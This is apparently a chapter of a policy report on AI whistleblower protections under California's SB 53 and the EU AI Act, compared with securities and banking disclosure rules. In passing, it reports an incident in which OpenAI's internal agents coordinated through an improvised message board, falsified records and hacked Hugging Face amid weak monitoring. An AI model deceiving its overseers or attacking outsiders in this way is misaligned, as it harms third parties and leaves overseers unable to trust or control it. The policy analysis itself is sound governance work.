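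The suit uses the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Bonta therefore doesn't have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident. He can argue instead that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about the safety of its tests. The state wants civil penalties and a court order making OpenAI change its practices, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026).

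OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A spokesperson said the company took misalignment seriously and had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General. The complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Without those details, the figure of 80 is hard to interpret, since it might include minor lapses as well as attacks on outsiders.

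Bonta may have another way to find out who decides at OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of Politico's reporting. If the lawsuit reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the state could ask whether that committee reviewed the internal model before the tests began, what it learned about the warning in May, and whether it had the power to stop the restart.

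## What whistleblower rules can bring to light

Rob Bonta may need years of litigation to find out who restarted OpenAI's hacking tests in July, but an employee who was in the meeting could tell him in an afternoon. A framework sets out how a company plans to make decisions, but employees see whether the safety committee met before a launch, whether its members had read the test results, and who prevailed if they objected.

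SB 53 turns some of what employees observe into evidence that a company broke the law. The governor's working group had warned that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. According to a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a company could release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. Large frontier developers must now follow their safety frameworks, so an employee who sees one skip a required review has seen it break the law. The state needs employees to report such violations because SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

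However, employees have less to report when a company's framework is permissive. Appendix B allows OpenAI's chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. An employee who saw this happen would know who held real authority over the release, but would have no breach to report.

### Who can report what, and to whom

The whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code protect a "covered employee", meaning one who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this could cover a large share of a lab's staff or only a few specialists. Information security staff might count because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A court could instead limit the term to the safety team, or to only those team members who work on catastrophic risks.

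In AGORA's copy of the statute, a covered employee may take information to:

- the Attorney General, including through an existing state hotline
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over her
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

A whistleblower doesn't have to tell her employer before going to the Attorney General, but she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either a danger or a violation. The danger must be a specific and substantial one that the company's activities pose to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The violation must be of SB 53's transparency rules, which include the company's duty to follow its own framework.

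The danger has to be very large. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents, whereas New York's law protects people who report a danger to even one person. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". That seems too strong, since the employee needs good reasons for her belief but doesn't have to prove it.

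She also doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt. The Labor Code uses the definition of a critical safety incident to determine who is covered, not what they may report. The San Francisco Public Press read the law differently, reporting that it mostly protects people only after an injury or death because three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. But when the outlet asked Senator Wiener whether the law protected people who raise concerns before any harm occurs, he answered, "I think it would be before or after," and the text supports his reading.

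Journalists and the public aren't on SB 53's list of recipients, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when a danger is imminent. So the chapter wouldn't protect the people who told Reuters about gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, even if they were covered employees. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that it is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that some safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic quit in February 2026 and publicly warned of the risks. Researchers who resign can no longer be fired for speaking out, but they also can no longer see what the company decides.

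### Proving retaliation

A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. If she sues, she first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the company did to her (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons independent of her report.

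Suppose an engineer reports a skipped review in March and the company dismisses her in May, citing poor work. She can win the first stage even if her work was poor, as long as the report also contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to show that it would have dismissed her for poor work even without the report.

A court can issue a temporary order protecting the whistleblower while her case continues. When deciding, it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak without the order. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

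The financial deterrent against retaliation is weaker. LawAI puts the state's maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of the maximum for breaching a framework. Luskin adds that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, while the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, provides for reinstatement and back pay with interest.

SB 53 also permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, according to Luskin. A retaliation case can turn into an inquiry into the decision the employee complained about. In open court, the two sides might have to explain who skipped the review and why, but arbitration could keep that evidence from the public. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in 2025, would void such arbitration agreements and cover contractors, but it isn't law.

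### The anonymous channel inside the company

Each large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

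The quarterly rule could change who has real authority, because it gives directors information they haven't asked for. OpenAI's directors otherwise have to request reports. Under the rule, a covered employee's complaint that the chief executive ignored a test result would have to reach the other directors within about three months. The statute refers to sharing the "disclosures and responses" themselves, so a two-page summary by management arguably wouldn't be enough.

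A three-month reporting interval is slow for a fast-moving problem. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board. If a covered employee had reported it through this channel as a sign of catastrophic danger, and OpenAI shared reports with directors at the end of each calendar quarter, the directors would have heard by 30 June, days before the July outage. On a different quarterly schedule, they might not have heard until after the attack on Hugging Face.

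The channel has weaknesses that could discourage people from using it. LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which is easier when few employees are eligible. The company's own lawyers could run the channel, although their duty is to the company. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her reasons are weak, the company could identify her and dismiss her for a report she was entitled to make, and she would have no claim under this chapter.

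Companies had made their own promises before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, and its Preparedness Framework lets any employee use that policy to report a suspected violation. In the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned the officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly, which goes further than SB 53. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said only that employees had whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Anthropic's text was the clearest about who would receive a complaint, but that officer also shared responsibility for the company's main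 safety decisions.

### The people SB 53 leaves out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors and board members, but the September 2025 amendments dropped the last two groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff warned that this left auditors unprotected, along with red-teamers, who attack models to find their flaws. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch argue that outside evaluators are among the people best placed to oversee models, because they don't face an employee's conflicting incentives. A non-disclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the company's board.

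Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies feared leaks of trade secrets and unfair use of the protections. Fear of leaks would be a stronger reason to restrict disclosure to the press than to restrict who may report to the Attorney General. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that existing law set a clear standard by tying protection to illegal acts, and that researchers may seriously disagree about what counts as a danger.

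That existing law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills part of the gap. It protects any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. LawAI had argued that a new law for AI staff would be redundant unless it also covered dangers that involve no violation of law. SB 53 protects reports of such dangers, but only by covered employees. It helps other employees indirectly, by creating new legal duties whose violation they can report.

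The table shows whether these two laws protect someone who reports to the Attorney General.

| What the person saw | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor or outside evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A large developer skipped a review that its framework requires | Yes | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No |
| A model poses a catastrophic risk, but the company broke no rule | Yes | No | No |
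| An executive overruled safety staff, as the framework allows, and the danger is less than catastrophic | No | No | No |

Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that some contractors count as employees. The last row is the biggest problem for anyone trying to learn who decides, because it covers many of the ordinary disagreements that show who has real authority.

### A wider definition of an incident

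The Labor Code repeats the definition of a critical safety incident that companies use for their reports to Cal OES, with two changes. The Labor Code's version covers all foundation models, including those too small to count as frontier models. Its category for stolen or altered weights also includes cases that cause only property damage or loss, although a fall in the company's share price doesn't count. A theft of weights that caused property loss but no injuries could therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules even though the company wouldn't have to report it to Cal OES.

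The wider definition helps more people qualify as covered employees, such as someone who guards the weights of a smaller model. She can report a theft of those weights only if it involves a catastrophic danger or a violation. The chapter's definition of catastrophic risk also covers any foundation model, so she can report such a danger even from a model that her company's framework doesn't cover.

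An employee can also challenge a company's decision not to report an incident. Cal OES thought the July hack fell below the reporting threshold. But a covered employee who had seen the agents' falsified records that month could have had reasonable cause to believe that the deception category applied. She could have told the Attorney General that OpenAI owed the state a report, and her protection wouldn't have depended on whether Cal OES agreed.

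### Reporting to the EU

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Protection against retaliation for such reports began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, as well as relatives who might face retaliation over a report. In limited cases it also protects people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.

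An employee may also find it easier to identify a breach in Europe. The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so she can argue that a reckless release was illegal even if the company's framework allowed it.

The AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. Without giving their names, they can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Members of the public have a separate complaints form, but they must identify themselves. For about the first eight months, users of the whistleblower channel had encryption and the office's promise of confidentiality but not the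 legal protection of the EU Whistleblower Directive, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted.

A tip could also help the AI Office use Measure 10.1 of the Code, because an employee can tell the office which key decision to ask about.

But most of the companies involved are American. Ganz and Koch suggest that US insiders may take their concerns to Europe if no American agency has the expertise to understand them. An employee in San Francisco who did so would take a risk, because the AI Office isn't on SB 53's list of recipients. The directive takes effect through the laws of EU member states, so it might not help her if her employer dismissed her in California.

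Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the measure lists examples of what one looks like. Leaders explain the Framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, and the people who assess risk are independent enough to be unbiased. In such a company, staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on the reports it receives. It also tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against those who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

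These are only examples, so a signatory could describe its risk culture without running a survey. If it ran one and published the result, outsiders would have one of the few numbers about governance that they could compare from year to year.

### What is known about 2026

No public record shows how many people have used SB 53's channels or the AI Office's tool. The known disputes have become public through courts and the press.

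In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company in a California state court. He claims that his efforts to put guardrails on its chatbot, Grok, made him a target for the company's leaders, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reported that he had also raised concerns about discriminatory bias. These are only allegations so far. Whether SB 53 protects him would depend on when xAI dismissed him, what his job was, and whether his warnings concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If the case produced evidence about which leaders rejected his guardrails, outsiders would learn something that xAI's frameworks leave out.

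In October OpenAI defended firing several safety researchers, saying it did so over a "breach of trust". The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If they are right, the firings harm more than the researchers themselves, because the state relies on people in the same jobs to report violations.

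The California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't show whether the new channel works. In the opening of the complaint, the Attorney General blames the July attack partly on the company's internal culture, which employees would be well placed to describe, but mentions no employee report.

Some insiders may doubt that a report would achieve anything. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, so the result may reflect a small group. They also report that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert. That may not be enough, because according to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a covered employee reports a danger that breaks no law.

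### What the Attorney General's yearly summary could tell outsiders

Covered employees' reports under SB 53 are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General publish a complaint, or a summary of it, when this served the public interest, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

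Under SB 53, outsiders will have to rely on a yearly report to the legislature and the governor, starting on 1 January 2027. It must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed. It must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety. An invented example might read:

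The Attorney General reviewed 14 reports from covered employees. Nine alleged that a developer had not followed its framework, three alleged a false statement, and two alleged a catastrophic danger.

From this, an outsider would learn that people use the channel and that broken frameworks are the most common complaint. A second year's figures would show whether complaints were rising. But the outsider wouldn't know whether the nine reports concerned nine separate launches or the same one, which companies the whistleblowers worked for, or whether the allegations were true.

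A total of zero would be even harder to interpret. Companies might be following their frameworks, employees might be too frightened to report, or employees might have reported through routes that the summary doesn't have to count. Those routes include companies' internal channels, reports to federal authorities, and reports by other staff under section 1102.5.

Anonymity is also harder to protect when so few companies build frontier models. If the summary mentioned that a chief executive had overruled a safety advisory group, many readers would guess that the company was OpenAI, and colleagues might work out who had reported it. To protect the whistleblower, the Attorney General would probably have to remove the job titles and the sequence of events, which outsiders need in order to tell who made the decision.

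The Attorney General could still publish more than a count of allegations. A sentence such as "In six of the nine reports, the employee said that an executive had overruled safety staff" would identify nobody and would give the public some evidence of how often executives across the industry override safety staff. SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to include such a sentence.

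## What older disclosure laws produced

SB 53 is less than a year old, but disclosure rules in securities and banking law have a longer record. Since 2004, larger American public companies have had to report whether their financial controls work, and since 2005 most public companies have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Since 2016, British banks have had to tell regulators which executive is responsible for what. Researchers have studied the American rules much more, but the British rule is the closest precedent for the responsibility scheme in the EU's Code.

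### Risk factors in annual reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to discuss the most significant factors that make them speculative or risky. They don't have to estimate how likely each risk is or what it would cost. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, supported the rule as a commissioner in 2005. He recalled in February 2026, in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night".

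*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) found that companies' risk factor sections averaged 4,902 words in the rule's first years, about 11% of the whole annual report. Some of this text was close to worthless. The paper quotes the gun maker Remington, which warned investors in 2009 about "weather and other Acts of God".

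In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) examined 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000, and the amount of boilerplate tripled. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across all companies that year. Names, dates and figures made up a smaller share of the text over time.

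The researchers used software that sorts text into topics by which words tend to appear together. Of the 150 topics, three accounted for virtually all of the growth in text: risk factors, internal controls, and "fair value" (estimates of what assets are worth). New rules had prompted companies to write about all three. Companies often used especially generic text to comply with rules that were less relevant to them. xAI's two sentences on governance may be another example, since a company without a safety committee has little to describe.

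Still, a long, repetitive section can contain some information. Campbell and colleagues searched 9,076 reports from fiscal years 2005 to 2008 for more than 300 risk-related keywords. Companies that faced more of a particular kind of risk, such as lawsuits, devoted more of the section to it. Investors seem to have learned something from the text, because when a company disclosed more risk than expected from its circumstances and its previous report, its share price tended to fall around the filing date and to be more volatile over the following year.

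Investors learned more when risk disclosures were specific. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, studied 14,865 reports from 2006 to 2011 and found that share prices moved more after companies filed more specific risk factors. They measured specificity by counting the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and dividing the total by the section's length. By this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a sentence that names neither the segment nor the supplier.

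The researchers also checked whether companies that describe their risks specifically simply have more volatile shares. They compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its share price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed, and found no relationship. In a smaller sample, Morgan Stanley analysts reliably judged the range of possible share prices only for companies with highly specific risk factors.

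A typical increase in specificity (one standard deviation) added only 0.08 percentage points to an average price movement of 4%. The effect appeared only among companies that reported no research and development spending, although the difference between them and companies that did report it was statistically clear only for trading volume. Hope and colleagues think companies with valuable secrets write vaguely to keep those secrets from competitors. AI developers spend heavily on research, so they have the same motive, though it hardly applies to disclosing who approves a release.

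The risk-factor section also seems to have become less useful over time. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that markets reacted much less to unexpected risk factors from 2009 to 2014 than from 2006 to 2008. The link between what companies disclosed and their later risk of bankruptcy also weakened. This helps explain why academics, who mostly had data from the early years, were more positive about the section than regulators were. AI frameworks could also become less useful over time, even if the first ones are good.

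### Why companies keep writing boilerplate

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) suggests that so many companies don't supply specific text, even if investors value it, because judges and regulators reward generic text.

A 1995 American law shields companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. The congressional report on the law said that boilerplate wouldn't count. But in 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015, judges were less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate when they were longer and less specific. A vague warning covers more of what might go wrong. One judge, ruling for Motorola, mentioned that its risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) argues that the mandatory risk factor section may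 itself have given companies this legal protection.

The SEC's reviewers, however, were less likely to query a company's risk factors when the wording resembled that of others in its industry. They queried the risk factors in about 5% of the 33,725 company-years sampled. One likely reason for the pattern is that the same staff review many companies in an industry, so unusual text stands out. But this is a correlation, and a company with unusual text may have unusual problems. In 200 of their letters, the reviewers asked for an additional risk factor 57 times and for the removal of one only 7 times. A lawyer advising a company would still reasonably conclude that copying other companies' wording is safe.

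In 2020, the SEC tried to shorten the risk factors section of companies' annual reports by requiring a summary whenever the section ran past fifteen pages. According to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, many companies added a summary without shortening the section, and at many large companies the section grew. He has suggested shielding companies from liability for leaving out risks that affect almost all companies.

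SB 53 also rewards vagueness, though AI companies protect themselves with vague promises rather than long lists of warnings. An official who compared xAI's framework with others would find nothing odd about its governance section, which closely matches OpenAI's.

Required updates may be harder to fill with standard text. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* examines a rule requiring companies to update their risk factors between annual reports. Companies that published updates had lower share returns around the filing date than those that didn't. A change to the text was itself a signal, which is a good argument for SB 53's 30-day rule on publishing changes. But the signal may fade, since Beatty and colleagues traced much of the later decline to newly added risk factors.

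### Internal control reports under Sarbanes-Oxley

After accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. From August of that year, chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify that they had evaluated their companies' controls. From November 2004, Section 404 also required management to test the controls over financial reporting and publish a conclusion. At larger companies, an outside auditor had to give an opinion too.

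Unlike SB 53, the Act's rules define failure. A company can't call its controls effective if it has a "material weakness", which the auditing standard quoted by Ge and McVay (2005) defined as a deficiency that leaves "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement getting through. A sentence about appropriate governance wouldn't tell readers whether the company has such a weakness.

In the first year of Section 404, auditors reported material weaknesses at roughly one in six of the companies they examined. Bedard and Graham (2011) studied audit firms' records and found that auditors, rather than their clients, had detected about three quarters of the control problems that remained unfixed at the end of the year, mostly by testing the controls.

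Even so, the reports often failed to warn of weak controls. A company that restates its accounts admits that the earlier figures were wrong. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, selected restating companies whose errors stemmed from weak controls and checked their control reports for the years in question. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest had said that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years.

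Large companies, companies that needed outside capital, and companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were less likely to have reported weaknesses in their controls. Reporting was more common when auditors put in more effort or when the company had recently changed its auditor or management. The leading AI developers are large and keep raising capital, so on this evidence they are among the companies least likely to volunteer such weaknesses.

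A follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Wu looked at what happened to companies that did give a warning. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises the results for 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand, 314 acknowledged them only when they restated, and 211 did neither.

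The companies that had warned investors were about 6% more likely than the rest to face SEC action, 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action, and 15 to 26% more likely to lose a top executive. The researchers controlled for the size and duration of the error, but these companies may still have had worse problems that the data didn't capture. Their explanation is that an executive who has disclosed a weakness can't later claim not to have known about it.

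OpenAI took the same kind of risk when it admitted in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its internal monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report. If California penalises such admissions while companies with vaguer disclosures escape, it will repeat the mistake. The legislature could reduce this risk by setting lower penalties for companies that promptly disclose their own breaches and higher ones for those that conceal them.

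Illinois's annual audits will be the nearest American equivalent to Section 404 for AI safety. These auditors can check whether a company followed its framework, but the Sarbanes-Oxley evidence suggests that they may find fewer problems if they depend on the company for other business, and that they need a standard for what counts as a failure. If the framework requires only that senior leaders consider the risks, almost any meeting would satisfy it.

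### Britain's map of who is responsible

The Senior Managers Regime grew out of the same 2013 parliamentary inquiry that criticised the three lines model. The inquiry concluded that senior bankers had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", with so many people and committees sharing in each decision that regulators couldn't hold any one of them responsible.

Since March 2016, each bank has had to produce a "management responsibilities map". It names the directors and senior managers and sets out their responsibilities, their reporting lines and the bank's committees. It must also explain how people share or divide responsibilities, and it must leave no responsibility unassigned. The bank writes a separate "statement of responsibilities" for each senior manager, who signs it. Senior managers need the regulators' approval before they take up their posts, and the regulators receive the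 statement with the application. The bank must send a new version when the manager's responsibilities change significantly.

Descriptions on the official form for the statement should be short and clear, and they can't refer to other documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework wouldn't meet that standard, because readers have to look in an appendix to a different document to find out who approves a release.

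Two regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), read these documents. The public can look up who holds which senior post in an online register but can't see the maps or statements.

The documents matter because the regulators can use them to punish managers personally. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, the regulators can punish her by showing that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

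In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. Abarca was the senior manager responsible for the bank's IT outsourcing. According to the PRA, he hadn't made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the system. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he held the formal authority, but most of what he knew came from the supplier's account of its own readiness. The fine gives other managers a reason to inform themselves instead of approving whatever the people below them propose. It also encourages them to record what they asked and were told, which is evidence that most AI frameworks lack.

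In 2018, Britain's two financial regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblowing letter. California's maximum fine for retaliating against an AI whistleblower is $10,000, paid by the company rather than an executive.

Evaluations of the regime are positive, but their evidence is weak. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The PRA also concluded that the regime had made it easier to hold people to account. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and there was no comparison group. The FCA's 2019 review of banks was less positive about the regime's conduct rules and found that many firms couldn't explain what a breach would look like in their own business. Outside researchers can't read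 the maps, so they can't repeat Rice and Weber's test on them.

The regime also costs a lot to run. In July 2025 the Treasury set out plans to halve the burden on firms, and the regulators proposed letting them file updated statements less often.

The Code's grid resembles the British map, with oversight at the top and risk ownership spread among executives. But a signatory can fill in the grid with job titles or even teams, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve its choice of risk officer. If the company breaks the AI Act, the Commission can fine it, but not its risk officer or head of product.

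Unlike the Code, banking law also protects the person who objects to risky decisions. In Britain, a named senior manager, usually the chair of the board's risk committee, must safeguard the independence of the risk function. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 bars a bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of "the management body in its supervisory function". The Code uses almost the same terms but doesn't include this rule.

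### The general case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure laws usually fail and that lawmakers should mostly stop passing them. For disclosure to work, they say, lawmakers have to specify the right information, companies have to supply it properly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it well. Each of these steps is difficult, and each new disclosure leaves readers with less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep passing the rules anyway because they cost the government little and offend few people.

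Their examples mostly involve ordinary people, such as patients and borrowers given pages of text they don't want to read. That part of the argument applies poorly to AI frameworks, because the readers who matter are regulators, journalists, researchers and rival companies, and they have only about a dozen documents to read. The Midas Project compared a system card with a table in OpenAI's framework within days. The argument about lawmakers applies much better, since California's legislature never asked companies who approves a release.

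Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 transparency policies for *Full Disclosure* (2007) and were more hopeful. They found many failures too, but thought disclosure could work when it set off a cycle in which people get the information when they make a choice, they choose differently, and the company notices and changes its behaviour.

The best-known example of successful disclosure was restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles, where restaurants had to display a letter grade in the window from 1998. Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. In 2019 Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader showed that this result didn't hold up, because a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades arrived, and illness then fell by similar amounts in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The cycle is still a sensible account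 of what disclosure needs, but the Los Angeles grades are no longer good evidence that disclosure works.

Ho is also an author of a January 2026 paper about AI. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examine rules that make developers describe their training data, including California's AB 2013, and identify three gaps:

- The specification gap lies between a law's aim and what it makes companies disclose. A summary can tell a reader that a dataset contains personal information, but a person who wants to know whether it contains hers would need some way to search it.
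- The enforcement gap lies between the duty on paper and any check that companies have told the truth. Nobody can find out by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data. The push to check may have to come from workers or suppliers who know that a statement is wrong.
- The impact gap lies between disclosure and any change in what developers do or the public understands.

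All three apply to governance. Testing a model can't show who approved it or who consented to the use of their data, so the state depends on insiders for both. But the specification gap would be much easier to close for governance than for training data, because a company can name the person who approves a release in one sentence, while giving outsiders access to training data may expose private information and trade secrets.

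The impact gap is harder to close. An investor who dislikes the risks a company discloses can sell the shares, but someone who reads that an AI company's chief executive can overrule its safety group has no obvious way to act on it, unless they work there, buy from the company or enforce the law.

Disclosure rules can also change a company before anyone reads what it discloses. Some SEC rules require a company to explain itself if, for example, it has no nominating committee. Atkins says a company may decide it is safer to set up the committee than to risk looking deficient. He calls this "regulation by shaming" and objects that the SEC has no business steering governance this way. A legislature worried about catastrophic risk might welcome the effect, and could require any developer without an independent safety committee to explain why. Companies might respond, however, by creating committees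 with no staff or information.

### What SB 53 and the Code have in common with these laws

The table compares the features that seem to have made older disclosures more useful with the two AI regimes.

| Feature | Older law | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of changes | Quarterly updates to risk factors | Within 30 days, with reasons | AI Office gets the updated Framework within five business days |
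| A definition of failure | Material weakness | None for governance | None for governance |
| Outside testing of controls | Auditors, at larger companies | None | Assurance providers "if available" |
| Individuals who answer for an area | British senior managers | None | Roles or teams, without personal penalties |
| An official who can ask for a better answer | SEC and British regulators | None, though the Attorney General can investigate | AI Office |

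SB 53 is strongest on changes to safety frameworks, because it makes companies publish both the new text and the reasons for it. The Code's main strength is that an informed reader sees what companies disclose. Both lack the two strongest features of the older laws, compulsory outside testing and personal responsibility.

The comparison is flawed in several ways. Researchers can use restatements to identify companies that had bad controls, then check what those companies had said earlier. AI safety has no equivalent event. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack come closest, and a researcher could check whether OpenAI had warned of weak monitoring in its earlier documents. But a company with poor controls may go years without a visible incident.

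Accountants also broadly agree on what a correct set of accounts looks like, while AI developers can't yet agree on how to measure long-range autonomy. An auditor could therefore confirm that a committee had met and read the test results, but not judge whether the tests were any good.

British banks need a licence, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) alone employs well over a thousand people. The EU's AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety when its powers began. California doesn't license AI developers, so it has no equivalent of the PRA's power to refuse to approve a senior manager.

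The small number of frontier AI developers matters most when comparing their frameworks with older disclosures. Hope and colleagues needed thousands of reports to detect an effect of 0.08 percentage points, and a dozen frameworks are too few for that kind of study. With so few companies, one firm's wording can also become the industry standard within weeks. But a California official could read every frontier AI framework in a week and call each company to ask who has the final say on safety, whereas the SEC receives thousands of annual reports and has to rely on sampling and pattern-matching.
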